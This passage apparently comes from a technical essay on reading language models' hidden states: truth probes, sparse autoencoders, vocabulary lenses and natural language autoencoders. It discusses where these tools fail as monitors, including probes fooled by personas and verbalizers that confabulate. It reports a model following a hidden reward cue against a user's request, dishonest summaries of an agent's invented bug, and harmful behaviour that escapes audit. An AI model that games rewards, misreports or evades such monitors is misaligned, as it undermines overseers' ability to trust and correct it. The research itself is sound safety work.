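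A probe looks for one property that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of many features from the hidden states themselves. It approximates each state $x_t$ as $Dz_t$, where the columns of $D$ are the features and $z_t$ lists how active each one is. Most of the numbers in $z_t$ are zero. Training minimizes

$$\sum_t \Big( \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big)$$

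The first term is the error of the approximation. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the use of many features at once.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this formula contains an assumption about language. Minimizing it amounts to finding the most probable features, given some prior expectation of which features will occur. Since the penalty adds up separate terms for each position, the corresponding prior multiplies separate probabilities:

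$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_t P(z_t)$$

The autoencoder therefore assumes that the features at one word are independent of those at earlier words and that the number of active features follows the same pattern at every position.

The hidden states that Lubana and colleagues measured in two models fit neither assumption. The states varied in more dimensions later in a text, so a tool would need more features to describe them there. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a state.

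Ignoring these links can lead to misreadings. In "The old man the boat", the word "man" is a verb, but features from standard sparse autoencoders grouped the words according to the more obvious but incorrect reading. In stories, the features tended to group tokens by word rather than by the event they belonged to. Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each state into a part that can be predicted from earlier states and a part that is new. The predictable part recovered the correct grammar and grouped the words of a story by event. The method as a whole reconstructed hidden states about as accurately as standard autoencoders. It still assumes that the new parts are independent of one another, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may also be untrue.

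An autoencoder that assumes independence could still learn separate features for separate contexts, so the assumption doesn't by itself make a feature's meaning unstable. The problem Lampinen and colleagues raise occurs when people give a feature one label and expect it to hold throughout a conversation. Kozlowski and colleagues tested a truth probe built from eight such features. It correctly classified 97% of ordinary statements when the model had no persona, but only 88% when the model played a conservative.

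Newer designs make other assumptions about time. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level content stays roughly constant within a text. That assumption suits a text with a steady topic better than the staged argument about consciousness, in which the model's role changed with every message. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's signal remains in the hidden states after the token that activated it, and that earlier activations help reconstruct later states.

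### Why the readings reversed

The conversations may have changed what the model treats as true, which would explain the reversals. In that case the probe still works, but a high score shows only that the model treats a statement as true, so a monitor can't use it to judge whether the statement is accurate. The staged argument is evidence against this explanation, because a model that changes sides with every message is unlikely to have been persuaded of either view.

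Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found little change of this kind. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". When a prompt described the character, the model gave the character's identity every time it was asked, but the truth probe scored these statements only slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same topics. Further training on 300 answers in character raised the scores by 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

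Emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave much more widely, had a larger effect. Scores rose by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators. When challenged, the misaligned model also stood by its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained to play characters.

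These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues used a short description of a character and put the test statements in the user's messages, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations with the answers in the model's messages. This placement probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's messages. Conversation length may matter more, but the models and probes also differed.

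Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model took on a role, in which case the probe would show what the current character would call true. Kozlowski and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. Their probes, trained on uncontroversial statements without a persona, mostly remained accurate on such statements when the model played a liberal or a conservative. But on moral positions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" across three probes ranged from 3% to 21% for the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% for the conservative one. Such changes may not require an explicit role. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which one language model's assertion changed how another represented the truth of a claim while the two worked together.

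A lie detector that probes for conflict between what a model states and what it represents as true would miss falsehoods that fit the model's role, because a model fully in character would show no such conflict. The same probe might still help a monitor notice that the role had changed.

The probe may also never have measured truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes from earlier research on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed a true answer and the character's false answer after the same character prompt and checked which one each probe scored as more truthful. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. One probe, which relies on asking the model "Did you lie?", scored 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from a normal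 assistant prompt, but 0.33 when both answers followed the character prompt.

Many of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction, such as which brackets to use, and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on Llama.

Von Klinski and colleagues got better results by training a new probe on simple facts and on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. When both answers came after the character prompt, the new probe scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B, the model in the conversations about consciousness and chakras. Its lowest score on Gemma was 0.69, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. If the original probe was at fault, a monitor needs a better probe, and these results show that a single fixed direction can work for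 many roles.

But the stricter probe of Lampinen and colleagues was trained similarly, and its readings still reversed. The new probe reads the marker at the end of the model's message instead of the answer word, which may make it more reliable. Von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, though, so it might also fail in a long conversation.

The explanations can overlap, because a model may keep the information about what is true but store it differently when its task changes. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions that separate true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B when the model was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel where they first emerged, then at right angles, and almost opposite in the later layers. In the early and middle layers, a classifier fitted separately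 to each condition could tell true from false with high accuracy. The same kind of rotation appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to truth or lying.

Reading an earlier layer might therefore help a monitor when a model has simply been told to lie. It would have helped less in the chakras conversation, where the readings were already reversed in the first layers that Lampinen and colleagues could read reliably.

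A monitor could instead refit its probe during the conversation, but testing the probe on generic facts would not show whether it needed refitting. In both conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the probe kept working on those facts while its readings on the conversation's topic reversed. The monitor would need questions about that topic with known answers, which an auditor looking for a model's hidden aims usually doesn't have.

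## Reading hidden states through a fixed vocabulary

A vocabulary projection scores a hidden state against every token the model can output and lists the top ones, so an auditor can inspect a state without knowing what to look for. Unlike training a probe, this requires no labelled examples. But every reading has to be a token, and the same vector gets the same reading wherever it occurs. Vocabulary projections are therefore the clearest example of the fixed tools in the argument's second step.

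### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A model normally turns only its last hidden state into scores for tokens. In 2020 a researcher who writes as "nostalgebraist" applied the same operation to the states in earlier layers and called it the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state in layer $\ell$, $W$ is the model's own unembedding matrix, and norm is a rescaling step just before $W$. Each layer adds its result to the same vector, so the logit lens shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

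The article *J-Space* (2026) shows this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been" and "not" around layer 15. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. This is roughly true near the end of a model, but readings from earlier layers are often gibberish.

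The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the change of coordinates with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final next-token probabilities. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the model's output but less useful for finding the steps in between.

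Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compared both tools with a new one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question with the answer "red" and the unwritten intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens's top reading was "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. In the first third of the model, the matrix $A_\ell$ left the state almost unchanged, and the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of $b_\ell$. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every text, this advantage did not depend on what the state contained.

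### How the Jacobian lens works

The new tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from cause and effect. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the state at position $t$ in layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention can carry it to later positions. If $\delta$ is small enough, the final-layer state at a position $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later position, changes in proportion to it:

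$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the final state changes when number $j$ of the earlier state changes. For the smallest GPT-2, it would have 768 rows and 768 columns.

This matrix is different for every text and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all of them, using 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each from text like the model's training data:

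$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is a single matrix for each layer. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat it like a final state:

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

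The lens also gives each token $k$ a direction in layer $\ell$, $v_k = J_\ell^\top w_k$, where $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for that token. Apart from the rescaling, the token's score is the dot product of $v_k$ and the state. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out, averaging the Jacobians also averages the directions, so $v_k$ is the direction in which a small change to the state raises the token's score fastest on average. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to look for a concept and to add or remove it.

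Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the text nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these steps more reliably than the other two on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and large for some other sets, including rhymes and arithmetic. It still beat both lenses when it was computed by averaging over only 10 prompts.

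Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains these results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before it is clear whether they will be needed. The logit lens may miss "basketball" because it is unlikely to be the next word. The Jacobian lens counts effects on later positions, where "basketball" is more likely to come up. Nanda attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured lead over the logit lens to this difference.

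The tuned lens has a different problem. It learns which final states usually follow a given state, so its reading of that state also includes what the model works out later. The Jacobian avoids this because it measures the effect of a change too small to set off further reasoning.

### What the average removes

Gurnee and colleagues average across prompts because a measurement from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty in language models, gives the same reason.

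In the invented story about Mara, the state at the full stop carries the number 12. If the text continues with "She uses 5. How many are left?", a slightly stronger 12 makes the model more likely to output "7". If the next question is which month has that number, it makes "December" more likely. The Jacobian for the first prompt alone would link the state to "7", and the Jacobian for the second would link it to "December". These effects have little in common across many prompts, but the tendency to output "12" recurs, so the average retains it.

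The average can also remove something that matters. Suppose that adding one unit of a direction $d$ to a state raises the score of "yes" by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in another. If the two contexts are equally common, the average effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

The lens's score for "yes" doesn't depend on how much of $d$ the state contains, even though $d$ might decide the answer in both contexts. Another direction that raises "yes" by only 0.1 in both contexts does affect the score, because its average effect is 0.1. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because zero is the correct average for $d$. If the first context were three times as common as the second, the average for $d$ would be 0.5, and the lens would give its effect the wrong sign whenever the second context occurred.

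The "yes" direction in the steering experiment by Lampinen and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, since its effect reversed after the conversation about chakras.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they split the strength of its average effect into three factors:

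$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the effect stays the same across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). In the example with "yes", $a$ is 1 but $\rho_c$ is 0. Ostrow and colleagues' own example of an instruction that lowers $\rho_c$ is telling a model that "today is opposite day". They also warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, and they found clear differences between the average and the individual Jacobians in four open models.

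A small $\rho_\tau$ causes a similar loss. A direction that affects only the next word, or whose effect keeps reversing from one word to the next, contributes little to the average. The lens therefore shows lasting content, such as the topic of a document, more clearly than short-lived content, such as the type of the next word.

These losses concern what the model does with a state. The preceding text also changes the state itself, and the lens's output can still reflect that change. An auditor who suspects that a direction has a different effect in a particular conversation can compute the Jacobian for that conversation, as other interpretability methods already do for single prompts. This recovers the local effect, but the auditor then has to separate what the state represents from how the model uses it there.

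### What the lens finds

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives readable results mainly between layers 38 and 92. In these layers, the same words tend to stay near the top of the lists over several positions, and they often name something that isn't in the text and isn't the next word. In earlier layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the word the model is about to write.

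Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly without writing any steps. The lens ranked 21 highest around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers, matching the order of steps in the calculation. In another test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence.

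On the spider prompt in Gemma, *J-Space* found that "spiders" was the top reading of the Jacobian lens in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed nothing comparable until after layer 26.

A word in the list might still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. For "spider" and "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and measured how much of each the state contained. They then swapped the two amounts:

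$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, recovers the two amounts from the state, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of the state outside these two directions stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions that required an unwritten intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model worked out the new answer from the new concept. If the swap had changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" happened to contain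 some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap would probably have worked at similar layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared how the readable part of a state and the rest of it affect the model's answers. For 90 questions, they estimated how the model represents each intermediate concept by averaging states from prompts that implied it in different ways, without using the lens. They split each estimate into a readable part, made up of up to 25 token directions, and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for 10–15% of the estimate's variance, but swapping it changed the answer more than twice as often as swapping the remainder.

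| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The tokens' own lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the estimate made up of token directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's token directions held at their original values | 6% |

The last row shows that even the remainder worked mostly by changing the readable part in later layers.

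Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that a model draws on one shared representation of a country to answer different questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the meaning of a state depended entirely on its use, each question would need its own direction for the country, and the edit could have changed no more than one answer.

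Results for other concepts were less consistent. Over all 192 trials, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. The model may process small numbers differently, or the directions it uses for them may not match those of the number tokens. The failure with number words matters for latent reasoning because much of the research on it uses arithmetic.

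Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks need the readable content by removing it. At each position, they removed the 10 most active token directions across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's 10 most likely next words, so that they would not simply stop it from saying the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. Its scores for judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

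The same procedure hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. A plausible reason is that the written steps store intermediate results that would otherwise have to remain in the hidden states.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, with a lens averaged over 25 prompts. They confirmed several, including that swaps change what the model reports and that the lens finds intermediate steps in multilingual prompts. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the model was weaker or because of mistakes in their set-up. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so these questions didn't show that Qwen had used the intermediate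 step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, since "France" and "Paris" may be so simply related that the model doesn't need two steps. Nanda still accepts the main claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared space the lens can partly read, but expects the lens to miss important content and give many false positives.

### What the lens misses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that every reading from all three lenses has to be a single token. "Blackmail" is more than one token for Claude, so it appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction in material that a model reads, appears as two words that the reader has to put together. A more diffuse concept may not match any token well enough to appear.

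The vocabulary affects what researchers can discover. Qwen's has many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the lens after ambiguous lines, such as the first line of what might be a poem. When they pushed the hidden states away from these tokens' directions, the model became worse at recognizing puns and continuing rhymes. They suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that no single English token would reveal.

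Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the vocabulary with a "template lens" that covers about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that would naturally continue with it, and the researchers averaged the model's states at the end of those passages. This lens found intermediate concepts of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones, while the Jacobian lens became much worse as the words got longer. The researchers could also use it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's states, which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, and someone still has to choose the words in advance.

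A longer vocabulary wouldn't show how the concepts fit together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight of what. Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" illustrates the same problem.

At some positions, the top tokens make no sense. They might reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognize. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. They also don't know whether the first third of the model looks noisy because there is nothing to report yet or because the lens can't read those layers.

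The lens also misses some information that the model uses. When a model continues a text with lines of equal width, it has to track how many characters it has written to break each line in the right place. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. The results were similar across 11 passages.

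Sometimes the lens shows the right word even though the model relies on something else. In the experiment that replaced "Spanish" with "French", the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task, but the swap did not affect two of them, continuing the passage and noticing that someone had inserted a French sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks like these as automatic, but they can't predict whether a new task will be automatic. They warn that training could also make a harmful behaviour automatic, and an audit with the lens might then not find it.

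### How much a vector can hold

The limits of a fixed vocabulary seem more serious when compared with the size of a hidden state. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most

$$\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they have a nominal ceiling of

$$768 \times 16 = 12{,}288 \text{ bits}$$

or about 787 times as much. If a state used all of this capacity, a list of ten words could describe only a tiny part of it.

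But the ceiling counts every pattern of bits as a separate message. Two vectors that differ only in the last digit of one number count as two messages, even if every later layer treats them the same. To use the full capacity, the model would need to give each pattern a different meaning and later tell them all apart.

A model can discard fine differences between inputs. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The proportions could in principle encode a long number, but by the middle of the model, the state kept little information beyond which of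 the two countries it was closer to.

As another rough comparison, the lens typically showed about 25 token directions active at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing 25 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, without regard to their order or strength, takes about 307 bits, which is about 20 times as much as one token but only 2.5% of the nominal ceiling. Many of the active tokens are related, so there may be fewer than 25 separate ideas, and even 307 bits may be too high. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in a single layer.

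The comparison leaves out how strongly each direction is active and everything outside the token directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the active token directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the states, and much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. *J-Space* notes that variance doesn't measure information, so the rest may hold more or less information than its share of the variance suggests. The 12,288 bits measure a model's capacity for content that no word expresses, not how much of that capacity it uses.

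### Why a model's reasoning might stay close to words

Lists of tokens explain much of models' behaviour, even though models can represent much more than words. One possible explanation is that a language model can act only by producing words, and its input is also mostly words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that intermediate results in a word-like form need little translation before the model can use them in its output. On this account, a model that generates images might develop a visual part of the same shared space.

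Nanda adds an explanation based on training. Many parts of a model read and write the same concept, so they need to use the same direction for it. Almost any direction would work, but some uses of a concept end with the model outputting its name, and training on those uses pulls the shared direction towards the direction for that name's output token. Other influences on the shared direction vary from text to text and tend to cancel out.

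There is some evidence that what a model is ready to say affects its unwritten reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical principles when a question added to an unfinished task asked it to reflect. They then tested it without the question, on cases where it had to summarize the work of an AI agent that had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda considers this weak evidence for the theory, because other accounts of how models work could have suggested the same training.

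The lens can show words that the model won't write. When Claude answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The English tokens seem to have named a concept that the model could express in either language.

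The reply doesn't show that all reasoning is word-like, because Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to find directions that affect the words the model outputs. It could not have found a space of concepts unrelated to words. In the early part of the readable range, later layers amplified some features from sparse autoencoders more strongly than the token directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the model's own format.

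Both explanations also depend on how developers train a model. An ordinary model has to turn its state into a token at every step, whereas a continuous thought only has to help the model reach a written answer. Nanda warns that after extensive training in latent reasoning, the directions a model uses may drift away from human language, and tools that translate them into words may stop working.

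## Translating hidden states into free text

Unlike a list of tokens, a sentence can show how concepts fit together, and so distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Researchers have therefore built verbalizers, language models that take in a hidden state and describe it in free text. The fourth step of the argument is that verbalizers don't solve the problem, because they can miss the context or produce fluent but false descriptions.

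### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no extra training when the same model produces and decodes the hidden state. A researcher runs the model on some text and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of the hidden states from that run with the saved one. If the saved state encodes a city, the model may continue the prompt with the city's name.

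Later methods train the verbalizer. Activation oracles, from Karvonen and colleagues (2025), answer questions about a hidden state, such as what language the text is in. They learn from examples with known answers. Researchers usually get these examples by giving the model an instruction and then asking about that instruction, so the examples cover only a narrow range of what a state might contain.

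The question put to an oracle can also lead it to invent an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewording the question moved the scores of oracles they had trained by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle reading the tokens just before an answer could barely predict whether the model would choose A or B, scoring 0.55 where chance is 0.5.

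### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a verbalizer designed to work without questions or known answers. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and here the compressed form is English text.

The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and the researchers replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with the hidden state $h$. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ that is four or five short passages long. The reconstructor $R$ tries to reproduce $h$ from this description alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a learned linear map turns its last hidden state into the reconstruction.

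Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it outputs sampled words, which training cannot adjust smoothly. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

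Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance explained:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

A copy of the model that has not been trained to take a middle-layer state in place of a word writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage cut off at a random point and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the hidden state at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the summary. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance after this warm start and, for three Claude models,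 60–80% after joint training.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the summaries. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

### One vector without its text

The verbalizer receives one vector as input and none of the surrounding text, so the same vector gives the same range of possible descriptions in any context. In this respect it is still a fixed translator, though it produces whole paragraphs.

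The verbalizer therefore has to infer the context. Suppose the state at the end of Mara's sentence carries the number 12, but the model has stored "eggs" only at an earlier position. The verbalizer can either leave out what there are twelve of or guess. It will probably guess, because it learned its style from detailed summaries of passages.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer given a single vector is less able to draw its own conclusions than a reader given the whole conversation.

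Researchers can easily check a description's statements about the context against the text itself. Many of these statements are confabulations, meaning they are fluent but false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the description of a couplet about a carrot includes the quote "Wearing my white jacket", words that appear nowhere in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the descriptions into separate claims and checked each one against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about finer details. The false claims were usually still related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description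 named a real chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

Claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final description. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for other evidence before trusting them. But neighbouring states share much of their content, so a verbalizer could repeat the same wrong guess at all of them. These checks also cover only claims about the text, because claims about what the model is thinking can't be compared with it.

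### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's description of the model's hidden state at the end of this line, before the model had written any of the next, mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme.

They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's hidden state at the line break:

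$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The change worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the other endings were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

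The result supports the claim about the rabbit but not the rest of the description. The invented white jacket was in both versions, so it would largely have cancelled out in the difference between them. The edit may also have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't include any number. They take this as evidence that the descriptions captured what the model believed about the reward.

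Šekrst and Geld (2026) propose a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers were penalized. This would show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

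### Why a good reconstruction can come from false statements

Reconstruction can't settle whether a description is true, because the two parts could agree on a different code. Let $\pi$ be any reversible change to the descriptions, such as exchanging "eggs" and "pencils" wherever they occur. A new verbalizer $V'$ applies this change to its output, and a new reconstructor $R'$ undoes it before reading:

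$$V'(h) = \pi(V(h)), \quad R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R'(V'(h)) = R(V(h))$$

The reconstructions and their error are identical, even though one verbalizer writes "pencils" whenever the other writes "eggs". The objective therefore doesn't favour the correct verbalizer. The preference for ordinary meanings has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what the two models have already learned about language, the warm start and the penalty on changes of style.

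An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed how much the warm start matters. Researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another on summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the verbalizers' statements were plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
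| Variance explained after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false summaries eventually reconstructed states almost as well as the other autoencoder, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Full training also made the ordinary verbalizer less truthful.

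Training did remove content that was merely useless. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false statement can help if it varies with the text.

The last word of the passage may be part of the explanation, because Claude almost always quoted it correctly, even in the false summaries. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that descriptions from Anthropic's released open verbalizers usually have three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token itself. When trained on only that paragraph of the summaries, the autoencoder still explained 67% of the variance.

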